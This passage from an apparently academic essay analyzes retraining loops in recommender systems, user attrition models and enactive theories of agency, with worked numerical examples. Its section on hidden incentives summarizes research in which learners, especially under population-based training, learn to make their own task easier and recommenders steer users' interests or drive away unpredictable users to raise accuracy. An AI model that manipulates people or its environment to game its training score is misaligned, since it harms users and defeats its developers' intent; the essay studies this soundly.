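which is Hardt's recursion with 1 + k in place of β and b in place of the signal. It settles at −b/k when k is between −2 and 0, and grows exponentially when k is positive.

Weak degeneracy is a much weaker property than its name suggests. In the simulation that Jiang and colleagues ran, a click changes the viewer's interest in an item by a step size drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and a missed click changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction. They write that, by their second theorem, interest in every item goes to an extreme. This is true when the step size is positive. When it is negative, a click lowers interest and a missed click raises it, so interest keeps drifting back towards zero. The item still meets the condition for weak degeneracy, because given unlimited time its interest will at some point exceed any given distance from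 zero.

The simulation is more informative about the recommender, which chose 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. With every method except random choice, both the displayed items and the viewer's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that exposure reinforced most. A recommender that knew the viewer's current interests exactly drove them to extremes faster than two standard algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and random choice was slowest. Accuracy made this drift worse because an accurate recommender picks what the viewer already likes and so strengthens it.

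The best remedies Jiang and colleagues found were continued random exploration and a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item is shown forever. They acknowledge that nobody observes interests directly, and that the viewers and items in their model don't influence one another.

Hardt's most striking theorem seems to point the other way. If only the ranking matters, engineers can rescale the whole set of predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Treat the predictions for all videos as one arrow, whose direction records their proportions, and let φ be its angle to the signal's arrow. Then, with the signal's arrow scaled to length 1,

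$$\tan\frac{\varphi_t}{2} \le \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\right)^{t}\tan\frac{\varphi_0}{2}$$

The fraction is below 1 for any positive α, so the predictions turn towards the signal unless they start out pointing in exactly the opposite direction. Stronger feedback slows the turn but doesn't prevent it.

Rescaling can let the signal correct an early mistake. Suppose two videos receive 0.2 and 0.1 per round from the signal, the feedback strength is 2, and the first model wrongly predicts 0 for the better video and 1 for the worse. Without rescaling, the next predictions are 0.2 and 2.1, then 0.6 and 4.3, then 1.4 and 8.7. The signal adds the same small amount each round while the predictions roughly double, so the mistake persists and the worse video's prediction settles at about five and a half times the better one's. With rescaling, the predictions never outgrow the signal, and the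 better video takes the lead in the thirteenth round.

The two results are compatible because one concerns a model's predictions, which an engineer can rescale, and the other concerns viewers' interests, which an engineer cannot. If exposure changes interests as Jiang and colleagues suppose, the part of the outcome that Hardt treats as fixed changes with the model, and retraining moves the model towards a target that it has helped to shift. Field evidence is mixed, so it is unclear how much this happens on real platforms.

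Rescaling also changes what happens when the signal disappears. If all videos get equal feedback, the ranking stays as it was, even if someone has scrambled it.

### Where Hardt's assumptions give way

Hardt lets the feedback differ between videos and between rounds, but the theorem that recovers the signal's direction in that setting requires the feedback to leave this direction unchanged. Unequal feedback generally violates that condition. Suppose video A has 2 minutes of stable signal and a feedback strength of 0.5, while video B has 1 minute and 0.9, perhaps because B's thumbnail works only at the top of the page. Without a penalty, they settle at 4 and 10 minutes, so the loop converges but ranks B above A, even though A has the stronger stable signal.

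A penalty helps here, because a heavier one makes every prediction smaller and leaves less for feedback to amplify. With δ = 1 the two predictions settle at 1.33 and 0.91 minutes, and A leads for any δ above 0.3. But the engineers would have to know roughly how unequal the feedback is to choose δ. Hardt's remark that retraining "eventually" settles on item quality needs this qualification.

If the engineers rescale instead and the signal disappears, unequal feedback makes the loop rank B above A. Each round multiplies A's prediction by 0.5 and B's by 0.9, so A shrinks relative to B by a factor of 0.56. After ten rounds A has less than 1% of B's prediction, and if someone pushes A back up, it shrinks again. The loop sustains this ranking even though the viewers' response is linear. The nonlinearity comes from the rescaling step, which the engineers added to control the loop.

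The signal may also drift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data in round t as a mixture, with a share w of records that the model does not influence:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-w_t)\,D(\theta) + w_t P_t$$

A constant outside share makes it easier for retraining to settle. If half of the records are beyond the model's influence, the convergence theorem holds at up to twice the sensitivity, and as the share approaches 1 the limit on sensitivity disappears. The outside distribution P can also change from round to round, in which case the stable model moves. Lee and Zrnic bound the extra loss of a platform that tracks it. The bound grows with the total distance the stable model moves, divided by one minus the factor by which each round shrinks the gap between the deployed model and the stable one.

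That division matters most where feedback is strong. If a video's appeal rises by 0.1 minutes per round, the prediction lags by 1 minute with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, but by only 0.2 minutes with α and β both 0.5. In effect, the strongly coupled loop averages over a long stretch of past signals. Hardt's theorem describes where such a loop ends up, but a platform whose catalogue and audience turn over within 44 rounds may never get there. Lee and Zrnic conclude that retraining on the latest data works under mild outside change but fails when the change is rapid and unpredictable.

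Feedback strength may also depend on viewers' choices. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who know that recommendations influence them and cut back on what they consume, either on a fixed schedule or in response to how far their opinions have moved. In the model, these users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in their opinions while still benefiting from the platform. Hardt's theorems allow β to change over time, but when users react to the size of the model's influence, β depends on the prediction and the response is no longer linear. Here the nonlinearity counteracts runaway growth, whereas in the threshold example it created a second resting point.

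Finally, the stable signal need not be quality. A misleading title that draws clicks at any position on the page produces as stable a signal as a good film does, and retraining would recover it just as well.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If a fixed share of each new training set is fresh human text, the gap between the model's predictions and that text shrinks geometrically, even when most of the data is synthetic. With synthetic text alone, the idealized model does not change. If developers keep all old text in a growing pool, the gap still closes, but much more slowly.

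### Withdrawing the signal

An experiment could distinguish these kinds of stable point. The experimenter withdraws the signal and keeps retraining the model. If the prediction fades, the point was externally supported. If it persists, the experimenter shifts it slightly to see whether it returns. The prediction returns at a self-supported point but not on the flat table.

Cell biologists have tested withdrawal on living cells. *Consecutive Positive Feedback Loops Create a Bistable Switch that Controls Preadipocyte-to-Adipocyte Conversion* concerns PPARγ, a protein whose level is high in precursor cells that turn into fat cells. A three-hour pulse of a drug that activates PPARγ left some precursor cells in the high state almost 48 hours after the drug was gone. No untreated control cells converted. Because only some of the treated cells stayed high, an average over all cells would have blurred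 the result. The same could happen on a platform that averages over thousands of videos on either side of a threshold.

Paige and colleagues distinguish a pulse, a passing disturbance, from a press, a lasting change in conditions. Nudging a prediction is a pulse, and withdrawing the signal is a press. They consider presses more informative for detecting hysteresis, but note that such experiments are largely infeasible for whole lakes and reefs. The experiments are more feasible on a platform, where engineers can give separate groups of users separate models and retrain each model only on its own group's log.

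However, the engineers cannot remove a video's appeal, so swapping predictions is more practical. Suppose two videos rest at 10 and 6 minutes in the loop with α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, and the engineers swap their predictions once. The signal pulls both back, and the correct order returns in the seventh round. In the threshold example, a swap between a video at 0.8 and one at 0 is permanent. A permanent swap can occur with either a self-supported order or a flat table, where predictions stay wherever they are put. The engineers would also need the small nudge to tell the two apart. A prediction nudged from 0.8 to 0.7 climbs back towards 0.8 if the order is self-supported and stays at 0.7 if the table is flat.

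The search experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues included such swaps, but without retraining, so it could not show whether a new order would last.

Such a test can mislead if it ends too soon. At a feedback strength of 0.9, a prediction loses half its value in about seven rounds, but at 0.99 it takes 69. In the slower case, an engineer who watched for a month of weekly retraining would report that the pattern had survived. Ecologists have the same trouble separating stable states from slow transients. Old records can also cause errors. If the training set still contains logs from before the withdrawal, the model will keep learning from a signal that no longer exists in the world.

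## How a deployment loop can fail or end

A loop is still running if its predictions fade after engineers withdraw the signal. Loops can also break down altogether, in three ways that are easy to confuse: retraining may stop converging on a stable model, the loop may run out of something it needs (such as viewers), or the company may switch it off.

Retraining can be unstable even when the loop has everything it needs to run. When the navigation service's error doubles each round, drivers still ask for routes, the log still fills up and the engineers still retrain. The resting point of 10 minutes still exists, and smaller retraining steps would lead back to it. If a video platform loses its viewers, however, no change to the training procedure can replace the missing watch times. A company can also cancel a platform that still has millions of contented viewers, perhaps because it has bought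 a rival.

Of the ways a loop can end, only running out resembles death in the enactive sense, in which a system can no longer meet the conditions for keeping itself going. A company can cancel a platform however well the loop is doing, so an observer learns nothing from the cancellation about the loop's own limits. This holds even though the loop, like a healthy animal that is shot, suddenly loses something it needs.

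### A metabolism that runs out of food

The same two researchers who built the habit-forming robot worked out what such a limit looks like in a much simpler system. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, simulate a metabolism with only two quantities. A is the concentration of the metabolism's own chemicals, and F is the concentration of food. The chemicals turn food into more of themselves, the same reaction runs backwards when A is high, and the chemicals steadily break down:

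$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}FA^2 - 0.075\,A^3 - A$$

With food fixed at 1.4, A has resting points at 0, 1.76 and 7.57. If A starts above 1.76, it goes to 7.57, and if it starts below, it goes to 0. The threshold example has the same layout, with resting points at 0, 0.2 and 0.8. When food falls below about 1.1, the upper two resting points merge and disappear, and A falls to 0 from any starting value. Just before they disappear, the metabolism can still rest at an A of about 3.7, so as food gets scarcer it collapses suddenly instead of dwindling smoothly to 0.

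Barandiaran and Egbert sort the living states by their prospects:

| Region | What happens to the metabolism |
|---|---|
| Viable | It survives if the food stays as it is |
| Precarious | It dies if the food stays as it is, but can recover if the food increases in time |
| Terminal | It dies however the food changes, because food can enter only so fast |

On this account, a metabolism can lose viability before it dies. Suppose A is 5 and food drops to 1. The metabolism is still alive, and it has more chemicals than it would need to survive at a food level of 1.4, but A is already falling toward 0. If food returns to 1.4 when A has fallen to 2, the metabolism recovers. If A has fallen to 1.5, it needs a food level of about 1.56 to recover, and if A has fallen to 1, it needs about 2.15.

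### A norm that comes in degrees

Earlier models of viability usually set a fixed boundary between a living system and a dead one. Barandiaran and Egbert object that such a boundary cannot represent a failure that the system can still reverse. Researchers also often chose the boundary themselves, whereas in the simulated metabolism it follows from the reactions, although the programmers chose the reaction rates.

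They derive a graded norm from the regions. For each precarious state, they calculate the slowest steady rise in food that would still bring the metabolism back to viability in time, and they call the set of these values the normative field. A slow rise is enough if the metabolism has plenty of chemicals left, but only a steep rise can save it when both food and chemicals are scarce. An observer can use the norm to judge whether the system needs a change and how urgently.

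To see how behaviour can meet such a norm, Barandiaran and Egbert put the metabolism into a simulated bacterium that swims in a patch of food. It swims straight when food seems to be increasing and otherwise turns in a random direction, but it makes errors because its sense of the change in food is noisy. They define behaviour as following the norm if its effect correlates positively with the normative field. Here, that means the behaviour raises the food level when the metabolism is in the precarious region.

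In one of three simulated runs, a bacterium started in the precarious region and twice moved the wrong way, but it recovered and survived. In another, a bacterium started farther from the food, drifted away from it at first, then turned back too late and died on the way. Barandiaran and Egbert divide the precarious region into an adaptive region, from which movement can save the bacterium, and a futile region, from which it cannot. Both regions depend on how fast the bacterium swims and where the food is, as well as on its metabolism.

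*Organizational accounts of malfunction* (Barandiaran, 2025) uses the same field to classify the parts of an organism. A part that changes things in the right direction but too slowly is subfunctional. One that fails to push in the right direction is malfunctional, and one that has no effect is nonfunctional.

The bacterium in the model senses only food, not its own store of chemicals, so it would move towards food in the same way even if it didn't need any. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that it follows its norm blindly and suggest that full agency may require behaviour that responds to the metabolism itself. They also doubt that a single reaction is enough to make a biological individual. The model is still useful here for the narrower purpose of distinguishing a limit that follows from how a system works from one that someone has chosen for it.

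### Users who leave

The usual theory of performative prediction has no such limit, because people respond to the model but never leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, let them leave. In their model, the expected number of users in a group changes as follows:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \nu(R_t)\,\lambda_t + b$$

Here λ is the number of users, b is the number of newcomers per round, and R is the group's average loss under the deployed model. The function ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises.

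Suppose ten people join each round. If the model predicts well enough to keep 90% of its users each round, the group settles at 100, because ten people then leave as ten arrive. If it keeps only 50%, the group settles at 20. If people stop joining, both groups shrink toward zero, though better predictions slow the decline. The group of 100 falls below one user after 44 rounds, and the group of 20 after five.

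The number of users follows the same recursion as Hardt's, with retention in place of feedback strength and newcomers in place of the stable signal. At any fixed retention below 100%, newcomers therefore sustain the number of users.

Retention depends on the model, which in turn depends on who has stayed. Hashimoto and colleagues give a small example in which every user in one group has the value −1 and every user in the other has 1. The model predicts a single number for everyone, the loss is the squared error, and each user stays with probability e^(−loss). When the groups are equally large, the best prediction is 0, so everyone has a loss of 1 and about 37% of users stay each round. If ten newcomers join each group every round, each group settles at about 16 users.

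A slight difference in size upsets this balance. The prediction moves towards the larger group, whose members then stay more often, while more members of the smaller group leave. By the formula, a small gap in size grows by about 10% per round. In the end the prediction is close to the larger group's value, and hardly anyone in that group leaves. In the smaller group the loss approaches 4 and retention falls to about 2%, so the group consists of roughly ten people, nearly all newcomers who will soon leave.

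This example combines instability with loss of participation. The shared prediction of 0 is an unstable fixed point, but retraining moves away from it only because people leave the service at different rates. Meanwhile, the service gains users overall.

Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a similar loop with a classifier that began with high accuracy on two groups. Each group gained 1,000 newcomers per round, and the share of users who stayed equalled the classifier's accuracy. In most runs with ordinary training, chance differences grew until one group lost accuracy after about 300 rounds. The researchers report that this group eventually supplied almost none of the data, which must mean a tiny share, since by their equation a group can't have fewer users than its newcomers.

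Distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model for the worst case among all data distributions close to the observed one, prevented the collapse. In effect, it ignores examples the model already handles well and gives extra weight to those with the largest losses. With this method, the simulated classifier stayed about 80% accurate for the minority group. The proof that such a group keeps its share of users assumes that it also makes up a sufficient share of newcomers.

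The evidence from real people is thinner. Hashimoto and colleagues asked crowd workers to copy tweets in either African-American English or Standard-American English with an autocomplete tool, and collected 1,000 responses about their satisfaction and whether they would keep using it. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median retention from 0.7 to 0.85. With ten newcomers per round, those rates would lead to 67 users with robust training and 33 with ordinary training. But the researchers simulated the rounds from the survey answers, so nobody actually joined or left a service. They also grouped workers by the dialect of the tweets they had to copy, not by how the workers themselves wrote.

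Engineers who want to keep every group of users need to know why people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that imposing a common fairness rule in every round can make a shrinking group shrink faster. Equalizing the groups' losses can work if people leave because of those losses, but if they leave for another reason, one group's share of the users can still fall.

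### Providers who need an audience

A platform can lose content providers as well as viewers. *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems* (Mladenov, Creager and colleagues, 2020) models content providers, such as musicians or video makers, who each need a certain amount of engagement in each period. Providers who get less than this leave, and the platform can no longer recommend their work.

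The smallest example has six users and three providers, each of whom needs two users per period to stay. The recommender knows everyone's tastes exactly. If it sends each user to the provider they like best, the first provider gets three users, the second gets two and the third gets one. The total benefit to users that period is 10 + 2ε, where ε is a small number that measures how slightly two of the users prefer one provider to the next. The third provider then leaves, the sixth user is left with a provider whose work is worth nothing to them, and the total falls permanently to 8 + 2ε.

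The recommender could instead send one of the first provider's users to the second and one of the second's to the third. Each provider would then have two users and stay, and the users' total would be 10 − 2ε in every period. With ε = 0.1, the users together are 0.4 worse off in the first period and 1.6 better off in each later one. Both outcomes are equilibria, in the sense that the set of remaining providers no longer changes, but they arise under different recommendation rules. The better one needs a rule that takes later periods into account.

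Mladenov and colleagues then compared the two approaches on artificial data in which some topics were much more popular than others. About 34 providers remained when the system always recommended the best match, compared with 42 under a rule that took the providers' thresholds into account. Users' average benefit was also higher under the second rule, at −3.40 instead of −5.68, where 0 is the maximum. Simulations with tastes estimated from film ratings and Twitter follows gave similar results, although some of the best-served users did worse under the second rule.

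These simulations assume that the platform knows every user's tastes and every threshold. Mladenov and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic and mention that real providers might lower their quality or change topic before they leave. Users' tastes and the recommender's estimates of them also stay fixed, so the model covers the loss of participants but not retraining.

This model has an all-or-nothing limit of the kind that Barandiaran and Egbert criticize, but a graded norm is easy to add. In an invented example, a musician needs 300 plays in a 30-day period and gets five a day. After 20 days she has 100 plays and needs 20 a day for the rest of the period. After 25 days she needs 35 a day, and after 28 days 80. If the platform can find at most 50 interested listeners a day, she is beyond rescue after 27 days, although her songs are still online. Before that she is in the precarious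 region, and the number of daily plays she needs corresponds to the normative field.

### Whose limit it is

A stable model usually doesn't require a minimum number of users, because the theory defines stability with respect to a distribution of data, which doesn't include the number of people. If half the viewers of the 8-minute video leave at random, the others still watch for 8 minutes on average and retraining still returns 8. The smaller log makes the estimate noisier, but the resting point moves only if the users who leave differ from those who stay, as in the example with two groups.

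A loop can also end because the firm closes a service that loses money. Suppose a service needs 50 users to cover its running costs. With ten newcomers per round, retention must be at least 0.8, because 10/(1 − 0.8) is 50. With a retention of 0.5, the number of users would be stable at 20, but the firm would close the service. The minimum retention depends on prices and server costs, and a firm with another profitable product might keep the service going anyway.

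The system could also be defined to include the users and the firm, since users pay the firm, the firm runs the servers and the servers keep the users. Bankruptcy would then be a limit of this wider system. Barandiaran leaves a little room for this view. He holds that an artefact's functions come from the social and technical setting in which people design, use and repair it, but he allows in a footnote, without pursuing the idea, that artefacts might have functions of their own within a wider form of life that includes that setting.

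Some patterns do have a limit of their own. In the threshold example, the click rate of 0.8 persists because viewers respond strongly to prominence. If they respond less, so that the constant 0.16 in the formula rises above 0.25, the resting points at 0.2 and 0.8 merge and disappear, as those of the metabolism do when food runs short. With a constant of 0.3, the prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.23 in nine rounds and to 0.15 in the tenth. If the viewers' old response returns after nine rounds, the prediction climbs back to 0.8. If it returns after ten, the prediction does not recover, because 0.15 is below the old threshold of 0.2. This limit depends on the viewers' response and the training rule together, not on the number of viewers.

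### Restoring a saved copy

A sceptic can object that none of this amounts to death, because engineers keep copies. If a model goes wrong, they can reload last month's parameters and lose nothing, whereas nobody can restore a dead bacterium. Barandiaran's distinction between two kinds of structure supports the objection. A rock holds together by itself until something breaks it, while a whirlpool or a living thing exists only as long as matter and energy flow through it. A file of parameters is much more like the rock.

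Restoring a saved copy of a model doesn't bring back the people the model had adapted to. Suppose a service has 100 users, keeps 90% of them each round and gains 10 newcomers. If its engineers deploy a worse model that keeps only 50%, the number of users eventually settles at about 20. When they restore the old model, the service has 28 users after one round and 35 after two, but it needs 20 rounds to get back to 90. If newcomers have stopped arriving in the meantime, it never gets there. In Mladenov and colleagues' example, a restored recommender can't send anyone to the third provider, because that provider has gone.

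The strength of this reply depends on how much the population remembers. In the basic theory the population has no memory, so restoring the parameters restores everything and the sceptic is right. In Brown and colleagues' version the population does remember, and engineers can save only the model from a stable pair of model and population. The example with steady newcomers falls between these cases, because the loss is real but temporary.

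Being able to copy a system does not by itself show that the system cannot die. Laboratories freeze bacteria and revive them later, but bacteria can still die when they are not frozen. Researchers could also save the nodes of Egbert and Barandiaran's robot and load them again. Beer and Di Paolo (2023) divide precariousness into systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility, and examine it using a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. Any computer can store a glider. However, they treat it as a toy model, so a sceptic could say that it illustrates precariousness without being precarious.

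The adaptive region in Barandiaran and Egbert's model includes only the states from which the bacterium can save itself by swimming. When engineers notice a decline and load an old copy of the deployed model, the help comes from outside the loop, as when a biologist adds sugar to a dish. A loop that relies on such help may last a long time without being adaptive in Barandiaran and Egbert's sense.

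### Steady states and self-maintenance

A loop that stays far from all these limits need not be maintaining itself either. Enactive philosophers have argued this against the free energy principle, a theory that describes living things as systems that keep to a characteristic range of states. Their counterexample is a crystal that forms in a saturated solution. It organizes itself, holds together and lasts, but once formed it does not keep producing its own parts. Reaching a steady state is therefore not enough for a system to maintain itself, because its processes must also keep regenerating it.

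They also argue from history that an organism in danger often survives by changing the conditions that produce its current behaviour, for instance by moving to a new place or learning a skill. A theory that assumes an unchanging distribution of states cannot account for such changes. Someone could reply that a whole life is one long steady state in which the organism switches between familiar routines. Enactivists answer that people also take up new activities, such as driving, and give up old ones, which a fixed pattern of switching does not cover.

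A performatively stable model resembles the crystal in this respect, because its parameters would stay the same without any retraining. The group of 100 users resembles a living thing in that ten people leave and ten arrive in every round while the total stays constant, but the loop does nothing to bring in the newcomers. If each user recruited others, the loop would produce its own replacements, but that alone would not make the group recover from a loss. With a retention of 0.9 and one recruit per ten users, 100 users would remain 100 and 70 would remain 70, as on the flat table in the linear loop.

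The enactive argument also requires regulation, which means that the system detects a dangerous trend and acts to reverse it. Mladenov and colleagues' improved recommender computes in advance which providers can survive together and then applies the same rule in every period, so it doesn't regulate in this sense. Mladenov and colleagues suggest a more flexible version, closer to the swimming bacterium, that would track each provider's audience and send extra users to an important provider after an unexpected drop.

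Among the methods that Hashimoto and colleagues tested, robust training may come closest to a loop that maintains its own users. When the model's losses on a group rise, robust training gives that group's examples more weight, without anyone having to identify the group. The next model then serves the group better, and more of its members stay. But the training responds to losses and not to the number of users, much as the bacterium senses food and not its own metabolism. If people leave because of the price, the losses on them stay the same and retraining does nothing to keep them.

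## Who sets the standard the loop follows

Robust training can keep a group of users on a service, but it does this by lowering a loss that engineers chose. The outside-optimizer argument, the strongest case for the equilibrium reading, starts from that choice. Hardt defines performative stability relative to a particular loss, so the same model can be stable under one loss and unstable under another.

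### The same viewers, different engineers

For the 10-minute video with a feedback strength of 0.9, a penalty of 0.1 cut the stable prediction from 1.0 to 0.5 times the signal. Viewers respond by the same formula with or without the penalty, so the engineers alone caused the change by adding it.

The choice of error measure matters just as much. Suppose that with a prediction of zero, a third of visitors would watch a video for 1 minute, a third for 2 minutes and a third for 9, and that each minute of predicted watch time adds half a minute for everyone. The average at zero is 4 minutes, so with squared error the loop settles at 8, as in the first watch-time example. If the engineers instead minimize the absolute error, which is lowest at the median, the loop settles at 4, because the median at zero is 2 minutes and 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4. Both models are stable, and visitors respond to predictions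 in the same way in both cases. The results differ only because squared error penalizes large misses more heavily.

The retraining schedule can matter too. In the navigation example, it decided whether the forecasts reached their resting point at all.

The loop's own history, by contrast, often has no lasting effect. Hardt proves that two linear loops that start from different models end up making the same predictions, even if the signal and the feedback strength change from round to round, as long as the feedback stays below 1 plus the penalty by some fixed margin. If the changes repeat, say between weekdays and weekends, the predictions settle into a repeating cycle that doesn't depend on the starting model either. History does matter for the simulated robot, whose early habits limit which others can form, and in the threshold example, where the starting value decides the final one.

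People who set up an optimization choose the standard for comparing answers, but they rarely know in advance which answer will come out best. So the fact that nobody chose the figure of 8 minutes is weak evidence for the self-sustaining reading.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, draws the line in similar terms, arguing that in agents norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. Farina and Perdomo use the word "equilibria" for the mixtures that no-regret learning reaches, and describe them as solutions whose predictions look optimal in hindsight, where "optimal" means lowest in loss. Vocabulary can't settle the matter, but the enactive literature has a more exact test of what an agent is.

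### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) starts from an idea that most earlier definitions share, that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. The paper turns this idea into three conditions.

To be an individual, a system must mark itself off from its surroundings. A table, a pen and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every system needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A cell avoids this regress because its own reactions build the membrane around it.

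Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its activity. Barandiaran and his co-authors reject energy use as the measure, because a gliding bird spends little energy and still acts. They also doubt that statistics could identify the source, since a diver and a person who falls off a cliff move through the air in almost the same way. The diver, however, changed the conditions of the interaction by jumping, a change they call modulation.

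Normativity requires the system to modulate its interaction according to a norm of its own. A planet cannot fail to obey gravity, but an agent can fail to do what it needs to do. They apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell |
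| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium that swims according to its metabolic needs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the bacterium counts as an agent in the interaction listed. The kitten is an agent at other times, but here its mother does the work.

Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent as a closed and precarious network of processes that modulates its coupling with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. They explicitly allow sensorimotor loops and social habits as well as chemical processes, so they would not rule out a deployment loop merely because software isn't alive.

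Plain retraining mostly fails the definition's individuality condition, though applying the definition to it is an inference, as before. Model parameters don't decay on their own, and two of the four links in the video platform's loop failed the closure test. An engineer could draw the boundary around the model, the training job or the whole company, and nothing in the retraining process favours any one of these.

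Asymmetry is harder to judge. Deployment changes what people watch, so the platform is clearly a source of activity. Each retraining also changes the platform's rule for responding to visitors, which looks like modulation. But retraining compares candidate models on a fixed log, so the effect a candidate would have on viewers doesn't count for or against it. The new model still changes viewing, but as a side effect of fitting last month's log.

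The loop does not meet the normativity condition. Barandiaran and colleagues note in a footnote that a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm, whatever the current state of the whole, acts as an external constraint on that whole. A loss function fits this description well, since it stays the same whether the service is doing well or about to close. If the engineers replaced squared error with absolute error overnight, retraining would move toward 4 minutes as smoothly as it had moved toward 8, and nothing in the loop would count as having gone wrong.

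Loops that people leave when the system makes errors are a partial exception, because reducing those errors both meets the engineers' standard and helps keep the loop going.

### Learning and steering

Plain retraining ignores its effects on people because of what it minimizes. When a new model θ′ replaces an old model θ, the performative risk changes for two reasons:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta')-\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta')-\ell(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D(\theta')}\,\ell(z;\theta')-\mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')}_{\text{steering}}$$

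The learning term is the change in loss on the existing data, and the steering term is the change in loss from altering the data. For the biased coin with a bias and a performative effect of 0.2 each, moving from the stable prediction of 75% to the optimal one of 83% gives a learning term of +0.0069 and a steering term of −0.0111, so the risk falls by 0.0042.

Retraining minimizes only the learning term, so it stays at 75%. A procedure that minimized the whole sum would move to 83%, because doing so changes the coin in a way that lowers the sum. This procedure comes closer than retraining to meeting the asymmetry condition, because it selects predictions partly for their effects on the world. The engineers' loss is still the standard for evaluating those effects, so the procedure comes no closer to meeting the normativity condition.

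A loop with no incentive to steer people can still change them a great deal. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) make this point about recommender systems in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They add that removing the incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as sound arguments.

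### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues studied whether engineers can accidentally train a learner to steer its environment. They call an incentive hidden if the learner would not come to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and training. They worried that a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure could reveal the incentive, so that the learner would act on it.

In one very simple test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the intended answer is 0 for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting slightly above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now and removes the whole variance of the first number from the error a round later. If that variance is above 0.25, influencing the next round this way lowers the total error.

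Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent alone almost never learned to make their own task easier, since each step lowered only the current error. In large populations, they often did learn this once an outer loop, population-based training, was added. This method trains many learners in parallel. At intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The gradient steps still lowered only the current error, but a learner that had made its own task easier scored better when the outer loop compared results, so its copies spread.

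Their other task was a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. Training rewarded only the current round, so the agent should always have defected, but with population-based training it often cooperated. Even without an outer loop, an agent trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its estimate of the value of cooperating included points that an earlier cooperative move had earned.

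Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. Adding an outer loop over a population of 20 recommenders made accuracy rise faster, users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. At equal accuracy, the outer loop increased drift only when accuracy was above about 60%, and reduced it below that.

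The researchers wrote the users' responses into the simulation, so it provides no evidence about how easily real readers change. It does support the claim that two algorithms with the same loss can differ in how much they steer users. As a remedy, the researchers proposed rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from its own earlier influence. This worked in the two simple tasks, though not perfectly when populations were small and selection was frequent, and it failed in the news simulation.

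Companies that test several models on live users and keep the best performer run something like this outer loop. This comparison is an inference, and a short test on separate groups of users would reveal less of the incentive than many rounds on the same users. But it suggests that a platform could end up steering its users even if nobody there had asked for it and every model came from plain retraining.

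This complicates the outside-optimizer argument but doesn't refute it. The loop would then pursue something its engineers never intended, but it would do so because steering improves the accuracy score they selected for. Raising that score can even threaten the loop's survival. If some users are easier to predict than others, a recommender can raise its accuracy by driving the less predictable ones away. For a system with a norm of its own, in the enactive sense, losing users would be bad if it depended on them.

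### A causal test for adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different test of agency, which does not require the system to maintain itself. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

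In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and goes left or right, but ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by going right and 30% of the time by going left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will start going left. The experimenter can infer from this that the mouse chooses its direction in order to reach the cheese.

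The experimenter has to make the change before the mouse settles on its behaviour, because changing a single trial without the mouse knowing would show only how a fixed habit performs in a new situation. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from mechanism variables, which set how the ordinary variables depend on each other. They intervene on mechanisms and see which other mechanisms change in response to identify agents.

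This distinction separates a deployed model from the loop of deployment, logging and retraining that produces it, because only the loop adapts. Suppose viewers of the 8-minute video come to distrust promoted videos, so that each predicted minute now shortens watch time by half a minute, while the stable signal stays at 4 minutes. The frozen model keeps predicting 8. Repeated retraining produces predictions of 0, 4, 2, 3 and 2.5, which approach 2.67.

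Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat together with its design process as an agent. The thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, because it no longer changes after training.

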